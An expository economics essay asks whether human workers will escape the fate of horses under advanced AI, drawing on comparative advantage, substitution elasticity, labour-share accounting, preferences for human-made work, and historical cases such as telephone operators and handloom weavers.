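*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory never applied to horses. The post responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that Ricardo's law does not guarantee that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. The economist David Ricardo illustrated the law with two countries producing cloth and wine. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit of each, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specialising, and either can stop trading if the terms leave it worse off than it would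 be without trade.

A horse had no such choice, because it did not own itself. The post compares the horse's position to Portugal's if a dictator of England conquered it. The dictator would still want to assign each country the work it did best, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted.

This explanation complements the one about the cost of keep. In Hendrickson's example, Betty can always grow 10 carrots on her own, no matter how productive Adam becomes, so she never has to accept a trade that leaves her with less. If 10 carrots are enough to live on and she owns her land, she is safe. If she rents it, a neighbour who can grow 80 carrots there can outbid her, and she can lose her livelihood without anyone conquering her. Comparative advantage is therefore much better protection for people with property than for people who have only their labour to sell.

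DeLong asks what would happen to people without property if they, like the horse, were no longer worth their keep. Mokyr and colleagues concede that some workers' wages may need topping up through redistribution, and that governments may have to provide more food, housing, education and health care. But comparative advantage does not ensure that governments will do either.

Readers of the post also noted that the simple theory leaves out the burden of dealing with the less capable producer. One compared hiring people to letting a toddler make dinner with 77 dollars' worth of ingredients. Supervision, delays and poor quality can make such help worth less than nothing. Another reader accepted that a superhuman AI would probably do better to hire people for some tasks, but doubted that these would pay enough to live on, except during an early transition. The same reader found it very implausible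 that there would be enough such tasks to support everyone.

### A model with two technologies

Hendrickson raises the problem of low wages himself, acknowledging that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone is living at subsistence level. He thinks the answer depends on how firms divide their investment between automation and new tasks for people. Tim H. sketched a small model of a similar choice in the discussion of his essay. In it, total output is

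Y = A_h K_h^(1−a) L^a + A_r K_r

The first term is what people produce with equipment. L is the number of workers, K_h is the capital they work with, such as tools and machinery, and A_h is the productivity of this way of working. The exponent a is labour's share of the income from this kind of production, traditionally about two-thirds. The second term is what machines produce without people, using capital K_r at productivity A_r. Both methods produce the same good.

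Investors put their capital wherever it earns more. A unit of capital in the machines always earns A_r. A unit used to equip workers earns (1−a) A_h (L/K_h)^a, which falls as each worker gets more equipment. Capital stops moving when the two returns are equal, and this determines how much equipment each worker has:

K_h/L = [(1−a) A_h/A_r]^(1/a)

If employers compete for workers, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or a A_h (K_h/L)^(1−a). Substituting the equipment per worker from the previous equation makes the wage proportional to A_h^(1/a) × A_r^(−(1−a)/a). If A_h grows at a rate g_h and A_r at a rate g_r, the wage therefore grows at approximately

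[g_h − (1−a) g_r]/a

Wages hold steady only if A_h grows at (1−a) times the rate of A_r. The table shows some other combinations for a = 2/3.

| Growth of A_r per year | Growth of A_h per year | Approximate change in wages per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | −5% |
| 10% | 2% | −2% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 4% | +1% |
| 5% | 2% | +0.5% |

If wages fall by 2 percent a year, they halve in about 35 years, even though people become steadily more productive with any given amount of equipment and society becomes much richer. Suppose workers start with 60 out of a total income of 100, and the amount of capital stays the same. After 20 years in which A_r grows by 10 percent a year and A_h by 2 percent, workers receive about 42 and the owners of capital about 269. Everyone who wants a job still has one, so the unemployment rate would not show that wages were falling.

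Wages fall in this case because capital moves away from workers. If each worker kept the same amount of equipment, wages would rise by 2 percent a year along with A_h. Mokyr and colleagues recount a related worry of Ricardo's, who changed his mind about machinery in 1821, partly because he thought money spent on machines reduced the funds available to pay workers. He considered this a rather special case, and expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually more demand for labour. More saving does not help workers in the two-technology model, because all the additional capital goes into machines that work without people.

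That result depends on the return on those machines never falling, however many there are. If they needed scarce land, energy or chips, the return on adding more would eventually fall, and investors would have a reason to equip people again. This is another form of Noah Smith's condition.

The outcome also depends on treating A_h and A_r as separate. In his pessimistic case, Tim H. assumes that A_h keeps growing at 1 to 2 percent a year while A_r growth accelerates to 10 percent or more. He guesses that the equivalent of A_h for horses was roughly fixed between 1910 and 1960. AI might improve the tools people use as well as the machines that replace them. If that raised A_h growth above 3.3 percent while A_r grew by 10 percent, wages would rise.

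These equations also apply only once machines can earn as much on their own as they do when people use them. Until then, nobody invests in machines that work alone, and wages rise both with A_h and with the amount of equipment per worker. Two centuries of mostly rising wages are therefore consistent with the model, but they are also consistent with machines never reaching that point.

The most important assumption is that the machines need no people and produce exactly what people produce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on a similar assumption, defining AGI as technology that can functionally substitute for human workers in all labour tasks. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), accepts that firms would use only AI if it were a perfect substitute for human labour and had any cost advantage. But he objects that the argument depends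 entirely on assuming perfect substitution.

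## Whether human labour can be replaced as fully as horse labour

A machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people and still not be a perfect substitute for them. In *What about the horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok explains that a perfect substitute has to replace workers at the same rate in every task. If one AI system does the work of ten software engineers, it must also do the work of ten mechanics, ten piano teachers and ten economists. A system that can replace 1,000 engineers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute, and its owner may do better to use it for software and hire people to do the economics.

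The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose AI becomes half as expensive relative to human workers. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much AI per worker and divide their spending between the two as before. If it is 2, they use four times as much AI per worker, and their spending on AI doubles relative to wages. If the two are perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite and firms buy only whichever is cheaper.

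According to Tabarrok, labour economists put the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers at just under 2. He argues that if workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes, AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people, because it differs from people far more than they differ from each other. Computers easily multiply ten-digit numbers, which people find hard, but have great trouble moving around in physical space, which people find easy.

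An elasticity of 2 would be good for wages but bad for the labour share. A simple formula for output with this elasticity is

Y = (½√L + ½√A)²

where L is human labour and A is the work of AI. If L stays at 1 while A grows from 1 to 100, output rises from 1 to 30.25. The wage, which is what one more unit of human labour adds to output, rises from 0.5 to 2.75. Workers earn five and a half times as much as before, but their share of income falls from 50 to 9 percent. With any elasticity above 1, the share heads towards zero as A keeps growing.

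The formula treats everything the economy produces as a single good. Tabarrok concedes that with many goods, people could produce more and still earn less, because AI might make what they produce so abundant that its price falls faster than their output grows. He thinks horses were in a worse position because engines were about 100 times better at every task horses did. Horses therefore had nothing to specialise in and did not become more productive, while the prices of food and transport fell.

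The history of the tractor fits this account only towards the end. Tractors were still far from perfect substitutes for horses in 1915, when the sales booklet said that farmers would always need some horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* cites that statement as an example of reassurance that came shortly before the collapse. An elasticity estimated in 1915 would have described only the tractors of that time. Tabarrok's figure of just under 2 measures substitution between two groups of people, so it is even weaker evidence about substitution between people and future AI.

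An imperfect substitute was also enough to put horses out of work. In the earlier example of ploughing and hauling, the tractor was five times as good as the horse at one task and ten times as good at the other, yet the horse's work was still worth less than the cost of keeping it.

Tabarrok himself says he would worry if AI stopped becoming more intelligent while robotics advanced quickly, because the difference between what machines and people do well would shrink. Fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could then replace many workers without making society much richer.

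Specialisation can also fail because work has to be handed over between people and AI. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps that a firm can give to people, to people using AI, or to AI alone. They show that assigning each step by comparative advantage can be a mistake when AI carries out several neighbouring steps in an unbroken chain. Suppose a report takes five steps and people have the comparative advantage in the third. A person doing that step would have to understand the AI's unfinished work and then hand it back. If these handovers cost the firm more than the person's advantage is worth, it will leave all five steps to AI.

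Many people could lose their jobs even if AI remains a limited substitute. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) presents a model in which AI learns from workers and displaces some of them. Fitted to US data, the model implies that labour productivity triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. The model can also settle into a state in which AI improves without limit and employment rises, so the 23 percent fall is one possible outcome rather than a forecast.

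### Specialised horses and versatile people

John Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, argues that horses were replaced because they were extremely specialised, not because they were low-skilled. They worked on farms, on roads and in war, but in each place they supplied force to push or pull things, so a better source of force could replace them almost everywhere.

Horton argues that low-paid workers are usually less specialised than this. Many truck drivers also sell, take inventory, do simple repairs or work in a warehouse, so a self-driving truck would take over only part of the job. Drivers who did lose their jobs could find other jobs at similar pay with little training. In the US wage data that Horton used, drivers of light trucks earned $16.38 an hour, customer service representatives $16.62 and construction labourers $17.57. Because the drivers would spread across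 many occupations, they would not push wages down much in any one.

Accountants earned $36.19 an hour in the same data. The large occupations with similar pay included nursing and computer systems analysis, which an accountant could not enter without a lot of retraining. Horton therefore thinks accountants resemble horses more than truck drivers do, although he thought accounting was far from being automated when he wrote.

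This argument works best if machines take over one occupation at a time. Horton lists 24 large occupations, with about 32 million workers, that pay roughly what truck driving pays or less. Seven of them, with nearly 12 million workers, are clerical or customer service jobs. An AI system that is good with language and records competes for all seven at once, and the clerks it displaces will apply for the same remaining jobs as the truck drivers. Coach horses could move to station work after 1830 because steam engines were bad at short trips on roads, but they had no other work to move to once a single type of engine could do both kinds of work.

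People can also learn to use the machine that replaces them. Tabarrok points out that farmers, unlike horses, can drive tractors, so they became far more productive and still make a living although food is cheap. As AI improves, he expects people to move into higher-level work in the same way. When AI can do a graduate student's research, the student might direct a laboratory of AI researchers, and other workers might run firms staffed by AI.

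How long this lasts depends on whether directing machines remains a human job. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell considers machines that can also start businesses, judge which products will sell, and predict people's tastes as well as another person could. Such machines could run the laboratory too. In the past, people usually did a new kind of work for years before anyone built a machine to do it. If AI can learn new work as quickly and cheaply as people can, people's versatility will no longer give them that head start.

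### Where the saved money goes

When firms use AI to save on wages, somebody has more money to spend. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the businesses most exposed to AI replace each dollar of labour with about 3 cents of AI. The other 97 cents can become lower prices, higher profits or new purchases. The paper, which examines spending by individual firms, stresses that its results do not show a fall in total demand for labour. It says demand might even rise if, for example, firms need enough people to set up and maintain AI systems.

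In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht defines the horse outcome strictly, as demand for human labour falling to zero. A café that replaces its barista with a machine still pays for human work if people grow or roast the coffee, drive it to the café, or clean the factory that makes the machine. For demand to reach zero, no spending on any good or service can pay for human work at any point in the supply chain. Albrecht sets out the mathematics in a working paper and describes most of it as basic accounting.

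The accounting fits on one line. If sᵢ is the share of total spending that goes to product i, and hᵢ is the part of that money that ends up paying people, then

labour share = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

The sum is zero only if h is zero for every product that anyone buys. Otherwise people still earn something, and the amount depends on both total spending and the share.

Albrecht offers several reasons to think that money will keep going to workers. Power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap and sold so well that textile employment rose for decades before it fell. Employment in the steel and car industries followed a similar course. American consumers spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where more of each dollar goes to workers. The industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their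 value added to labour, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least.

The software comparison is weak evidence that automation is harmless, because the industries that buy a lot of software may be those whose work already needed educated people. In the other examples, spending moved to human work when machines could do only part of what people wanted. Horses benefited in the same way from the extra trade that canals and railways brought.

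To show how far labour is from zero, Albrecht imagines that AI removes all human work from 85 percent of spending. The remaining 15 percent buys things such as elder care, surgery, live performance and skilled trades, in which at least 30 percent of the price pays for human labour. The labour share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 percent. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the two figures that go into it, which he chose for illustration. If 5 percent of spending went to such things instead of 15, the result would be 1.5 percent.

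### How much growth would make up for a smaller share

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who discussed these questions with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in 2026, puts the current labour share at about 60 percent. If the share fell to 4.5 percent, total income would have to grow about 13-fold (60/4.5) to keep total labour income at today's level. If it fell to 1.5 percent, total income would have to grow 40-fold.

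| Yearly growth of total income | Years until a 4.5% share equals today's labour income | Years until a 1.5% share does |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 131 | 186 |
| 5% | 53 | 76 |
| 10% | 27 | 39 |
| 20% | 14 | 20 |

If the labour share fell to 4.5 percent over 20 years, total income would have to grow by almost 14 percent a year for workers as a group to be no poorer at the end. AI that could take over 85 percent of the economy might well bring growth that fast. But if the growth came later than the job losses, workers could be much poorer for decades. The calculation assumes that the number of workers stays the same and that necessities such as housing do not become more expensive relative to everything else.

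### When human work is the scarce good

Trammell thinks the labour share will probably approach zero in the long run, but he begins his essay with an argument for the opposite. He calls some goods human-intrinsic because buyers specifically want a human to provide them, as with a concert by human musicians. The number of machines can grow almost without limit, while each person can supply at most one worker's labour.

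He measures a consumer's satisfaction as

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. However much people consume, machine-made goods can add at most 10 to their satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this consumer has only a mild taste for human work. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. The table keeps L at 1 and lets K grow.

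| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit of K | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

Human services come to account for nearly all spending because people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. This happens even though nobody likes the services more than before.

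Trammell's main objection to his own example is that K stands for a fixed set of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend almost all their money on singers. The share spent on singers is still close to zero a thousand years later, because people invented cars, smartphones and many other things that no number of yurts could replace. If AI keeps inventing goods like these, people may never have enough of what machines make.

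Coca-Cola is a smaller example. Original Coke's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as other drinks appeared, even though many people like Coke in particular and the company can limit its supply. If Coke's share fell from 50 to 20 percent, its sales would still have held steady as long as the whole market grew 2.5-fold, and Trammell writes that the supply of soda per American has grown by a large multiple. The example therefore supports his prediction about the labour share without implying that wages will fall.

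Human work will also compete with other things that remain scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, and raw materials. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of US output. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 percent. People, companies and governments may also spend without limit on contests, such as lawsuits, marketing or war, that are won by whoever has the most. If machines supply most of what these contests use, this spending would lower the labour share.

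Time is the scarce good that threatens human services most directly. An hour with a human performer is an hour away from whatever else a person could be enjoying. Trammell changes the formula to

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, the best choice is to spend no time on human services at all, even if they are free. Trammell compares this to driverless taxis: a rich person who prefers them would not take a ride with a human driver even at no charge.

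This objection is strong for entertainment but weaker for services that take up the customer's time anyway. Hearing a diagnosis from a doctor, an example Imas uses in his conversation with Patel, need not take a patient longer than hearing it from a machine. Machines might do the rest of the doctor's job, but the doctor would still have work if patients paid more for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Trammell accepts that people could add a small human step to an automated product, but doubts that a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch would satisfy anyone's wish for a human touch.

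Albrecht replies to Trammell that AI-made goods would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. That is true if the labour share is to fall to exactly zero. But Trammell considers a share that stays below 5 percent little different from zero for his main concerns, inequality and the concentration of influence over the future. Albrecht's bound of 4.5 percent is below that level, so both could be right.

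### What people pay for human work

Albrecht's case rests partly on how spending changes as people become richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used household data from the United States and India and postwar data for 39 countries to separate the effects of rising incomes and changing relative prices on the shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Higher income accounts for the bulk of the shift within countries, and Albrecht puts its share at over 75 percent.

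Richer people have therefore wanted more services, not just paid higher prices for them. But in all of these countries people provided most of the services because no machine could, so the data cannot show whether customers wanted a human teacher or simply wanted to learn. Trammell also cites Hubmer's study of 362 goods, which found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on goods whose supply chains use a lot of labour. The US labour share still fell, because people found new uses for machines faster than their tastes shifted towards human work. Imas doubts that the share has fallen, and cites research by Atkinson that keeps the accounting method constant.

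*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people will pay more for a good when the experimenters explicitly bar others from getting it. In one auction, each group bid for a single T-shirt, and average bids nearly doubled when bidders knew that others could not take part, according to Chicago Booth. This is good evidence that people never run out of things to want, since there is always something their neighbours cannot have, but it doesn't show that they want human work. The T-shirt was the same for everyone, and a company could equally restrict sales of something made by AI.

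In *What Will Be Scarce?*, Velikov attributes to Imas and Mandel another experiment, in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made artwork by 44 percent and of AI-generated artwork by 21 percent. Imas told Patel about a similar test in which people paid real money for an art print and each saw only one version of the offer. They valued a unique print by a person much more than a unique print by AI. Being told that there were 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the human print but did not change the price of the AI print. The two accounts differ on whether exclusivity adds value to AI art, but in both it adds more to human art.

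Researchers at Columbia Business School mixed 14 minor works by Gauguin, Warhol and other artists with 14 AI imitations of the same styles. People generally could not tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could. The school reports that in six experiments with 2,965 participants, the researchers changed the labels to see how this affected judgments of skill, creativity and market value. Participants often found a work more impressive when they believed a human had made it and compared it with AI art.

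People can prefer human work without being willing to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story and told them either that a human or that AI had written it. Halfway through, participants rated the story and stated how much of their payment for the study they would give up to read the rest. Those who believed that AI had written it found it less authentic and less evocative, but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Yet 40 percent of participants said they would pay less for AI-generated writing, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). Surveys that ask people whether they prefer human work may therefore overstate what they will spend on it.

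Heinrich (2026) registered a further test in *Valuing AI Art*, using auctions of artworks and of mugs printed with poems. Art and fiction are unusual products in any case, since buyers care far more about who made them than about who processed an insurance claim.

Imas's *What will be scarce?* opens with a more ordinary case, the coffee chain Starbucks. The company had increasingly automated its coffee-making to save money. By Velikov's account, it later decided that employing fewer baristas had been a mistake, and its chief executive said that customers valued handwritten notes, ceramic cups and good seats. Of these, only the notes need a barista. The machines could make coffee but not talk to customers, so the case shows little about how people would respond to machines that could do both.

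Imas told Patel that economists have no data on how strongly people would resist replacing the human part of most services, and that without such data he cannot predict how large this part of the economy will be. For people to differ from horses, he said, replacing the person must make the product worth less to the buyer.

Some horses pass this test. Americans still keep millions of them for recreation, because a tractor is no use to someone who wants to ride. Recreation was the horses' equivalent of the services that displaced workers moved into, though Albrecht writes that they had none. In 1999, recreation accounted for about a fifth as many animals as American farms had in 1918. Trammell makes the same comparison with racehorses, and suggests that wages could fall for everyone except, for example, outstanding musicians.

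Unlike recreational horses, people have their own money to spend on each other's work. Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the proceeds on human services. Patel worries that the money will gradually stop reaching human workers, because people will buy from automated firms, whose machines will never need a haircut or a concert. The firms' owners can spend their profits on human services, but some may prefer to compete over who is richest. Trammell points out that two such people could in principle push labour's share of income to zero by reinvesting everything in machines that build more machines.

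### Jobs, total wages and the share of income

If AI is an imperfect substitute for human labour, some employment will remain, though possibly at wages too low to live on. Versatility helps people whose occupation disappears find another, unless similar jobs have disappeared too. Under Albrecht's accounting, total labour income can be maintained if the economy grows enough, but the number of people who receive it is left open. A labour share of 4.5 percent could pay many carers or a few celebrated performers. Only a strong and lasting preference for human work would protect the labour share itself, and the evidence for such a preference comes mostly from art.

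Labour's share of income matters even if wages hold up, because a government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to look after them. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of total income when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 1.35 percent when the share is 4.5 percent, even if growth has kept every worker's pay at its present level.

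## What happened to workers whose occupations disappeared

Forecasts about AI often confuse how often past automation eliminated occupations, how much the workers in them lost, and how often total employment fell. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies switched more than half of the US network from human operators to dial telephones. In the smaller cities that made the change, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet the country had more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920, and young women in those cities were about as likely to have a job as before.

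### How often occupations disappear

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) tracks the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen attributes only one loss, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because demand fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports second-hand that 32 of the other losses were due to falling demand and five to obsolescence. The base rate therefore depends heavily on which losses a forecaster counts.

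| Cause of disappearance | Occupations lost, 1950–2010 | Share of 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 1 | 0.4% |
| Automation or obsolescence | 6 | 2.2% |
| Automation, obsolescence or falling demand | 38 | 14% |

The lowest figure leaves out cases relevant to whether AI will outcompete people. Telegraph operators, for example, lost their work to better technology even though no machine took over operating telegraphs. Some of the 32 occupations that lost their customers may also have been displaced by technology, since people often stop paying for a service once technology gives them an alternative.

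Bessen's count also ignores the size of each occupation, so one that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as a survivor. Conversable Economist writes that the United States had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950 and that the job then "just went away", whereas Bessen counts the occupation as having only shrunk. Bessen's list also dates from 1950, so it leaves out occupations that had already disappeared, such as that of the scribes who copied books. In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, Weber (2021) credits the printing press with ending that profession after some 4,500 years.

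An occupation can also survive for decades after a machine could replace it. Fox News reports that the automatic elevator dates from 1900 but Americans took another fifty years to feel comfortable riding in one. AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, took nearly a century to automate its switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganise the rest of its business around the new machines. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

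These delays make it hard to judge predictions of rapid automation. In 2013, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. They projected that nearly half of all jobs were at risk. Bessen points out that none of the 37 had been completely automated by 2016. That counts against their claim about the technology of 2013, but three years is a short test, given that automating elevators took fifty years.

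### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened to the operators themselves, using the fact that AT&T switched to dial telephones one city at a time. Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town 10 miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The study covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

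Following women from one census to the next is difficult because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by matching census records to family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch. They compared the operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not, a drop of about a third. Most operators were young and would have left anyway. Older women lost more, and those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women of all ages who still worked, former operators in cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their new occupations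 paid roughly 5 percent less, based on women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940.

A 1933 government report describes the first year after displacement for 78 telephone operators in two cities. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in shops, offices, factories and elsewhere. The remaining 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

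Women who reached working age after the change did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group telephone companies mostly hired from. The share with a job rose by 0.03 percentage points after a city switched, which is practically no change. Among those who worked, other occupations grew by almost exactly as much as telephone work shrank.

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women (percentage points) |
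|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Waitress | +0.81 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beautician | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |

Waitressing, which generally paid less than operating a switchboard, accounted for more than half of the gains. Overall, young women's occupations paid about 1 percent less than they would have without the change.

The finding of no overall job loss has a wide margin of error, from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The share of all young women working as operators fell by 0.66 points, which is within that range, so by the usual statistical standard the employment figures alone cannot quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced the lost jobs. The growth in waitressing makes this less likely. If the operators' jobs had vanished without replacement, every other occupation's share would have risen slightly in proportion,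 and waitressing would have gained only about 0.06 points.

The recovery also depended on whether other employers were hiring. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing also adjusted less well, probably because factories mostly hired men.

In 1920, 69 percent of operators in the telephone industry were between 16 and 25, but by 1940 only 28 percent were. Telephone companies still needed some experienced operators but had much less use for beginners. As in horse breeding, the number of new entrants fell before the total did.

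### Careers in declining occupations

Gradual decline is more common than a sudden change like the switch to dial telephones. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied occupations that shrank over many years. They used US government handbooks to identify occupations in which employment fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016, such as typists, welders and butchers. They then used official records to follow Swedish workers who had been in the same occupations in 1985 until 2013. The main sample was between 25 and 36 years old at the start, old enough to have settled on an occupation but too young to reach retirement age during the study.

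Swedish workers in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over 28 years than other Swedes of the same sex, age, education, income and region, a loss of about 1.4 years of average earnings. They also spent 2 percent less time in employment. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost only about 2 percent of their earnings, or about half a year's worth, and 1 percent of their employment.

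Workers who started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings, or between two and three years' worth. The simplest economic model predicts that they would lose the least. It assumes that anyone can change occupation freely, so the worst typists can become bad cashiers and lose little, while the best typists give up a skill that had paid well. Edin and colleagues think the prediction fails because changing jobs is costly, and more so for less able workers, who may take longer to find a new employer. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost.

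These estimates probably overstate the average loss, because they measure how far people in declining occupations fell behind everyone else, who probably gained from the same technologies. But the comparison would understate the harm if a technology reduced wages in most occupations at once, since the comparison group would lose too.

Sweden also has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept losses small. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though with less precise data. In both countries, most of these occupations shrank slowly enough that employers could hire fewer people and wait for existing workers to retire.

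When jobs disappear faster, workers can suffer much more. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, about 4 million American manufacturing jobs disappeared in seven years, partly because of Chinese competition. The economist David Autor, who studied this "China shock", told Persuasion that this was not a huge number in an economy with 155 to 160 million workers (about 2.5 percent). But the losses were concentrated in particular industries and towns, where there was no other factory work to move to. Many people left the labour force or took service jobs that typically paid much less. Autor also cites research by Amy Finkelstein linking manufacturing job losses in this period to higher death rates among non-elderly men.

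He argues that a labour market can cope with a change of 10 percentage points far more easily over ten years than overnight. The displaced workers in this case were competing with foreign workers rather than a machine, but they faced the same problem of finding something else to do.

### The handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers suffered a much larger and longer fall in earnings than the Swedish workers or the telephone operators. Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* gives the average weekly wage of a handloom weaver in Bolton, Lancashire, as 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and 5 shillings and sixpence in 1829–34, a fall of 83 percent in under forty years.

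The power loom caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' wages. Wages had already fallen by more than half by 1815, when there were still few power looms. Weaving by hand was fairly easy to learn, and the high wages of the 1790s had drawn many people into the trade. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, so weavers' purchasing power fell less from then on than their money wages did.

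Many handloom weavers stayed at their looms for years while their pay dwindled. In 1830 the occupation still existed and employed large numbers of people, so the weavers' hardship was visible only in their earnings, not in a count of occupations or jobs.

### Why automation did not reduce total employment

Handloom weavers were becoming poorer while weaving as a whole was expanding. According to Bessen, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Each hour of work now produced 50 times as much cloth, so sales must have grown more than 50-fold. Bessen attributes this to highly elastic demand, meaning that sales rose more than proportionally as prices fell.

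Suppose the price of cloth falls in proportion to the labour it takes to make. If e is the elasticity of demand, halving the labour in each yard multiplies sales by 2^e. Each yard now needs half as many workers, so

change in employment = 2^e / 2 = 2^(e−1)

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same machine reduces it by 29 percent.

Textile employment first rose and later fell because demand changed as cloth got cheaper. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes and bought many more as the price dropped. Once they had enough, they bought only a little more when the price fell further, and each improvement in the machines began to eliminate jobs. Nothing in the years of growth showed that this would happen, because the machines were doing the same thing before and after the turning point.

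Bank tellers may have followed the same course. In 2016, Bessen reported that their number had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000 despite the cash machine, and suggested that this might be typical of automation. Teller employment has since fallen sharply.

Automation can also move work from one occupation to another. Before the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set the type and redid it whenever the designer wanted a change. Desktop publishing software let designers make the changes themselves. The number of designers grew while the number of typesetters fell, so the software created jobs, but mostly not for the people who had lost theirs.

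Bessen found this pattern across the US economy between 1980 and 2013. Employment in occupations with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers, but an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more. The net gain was about 0.45 percent a year. Well-paid jobs increased and low-paid ones decreased. These are correlations, and employers in growing occupations may have had more money to spend on computers, but the results are hard to reconcile with computers destroying jobs overall.

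Much of the growth came from new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate is based on titles added to official lists of occupations. Many of these are specialised versions of older jobs, so the figure overstates how much of the work was completely new.

The telephone study shows how such specialities can arise. After a city switched to dial telephones, most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed a secretary. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted such help for years but could not compete with the telephone company to hire young women. The study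 found no clear fall in wages, although its data could not rule out a change of up to 10 percent in either direction.

### When the machine can also do the new work

This history gives good reason to expect that machines that take over particular tasks will not cause lasting mass unemployment. Looms, switchboards and computers each eliminated much work, but total employment kept growing. Even the switch to dial telephones, which removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city almost overnight, did not noticeably reduce employment in the next generation.

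The new jobs went to people because the machines could not do them. An automatic telephone exchange could connect calls but could not type a letter or serve lunch, so doctors who wanted typing done had to hire a person. If the exchange could also have typed, at a lower cost, the doctors would have bought machines instead.

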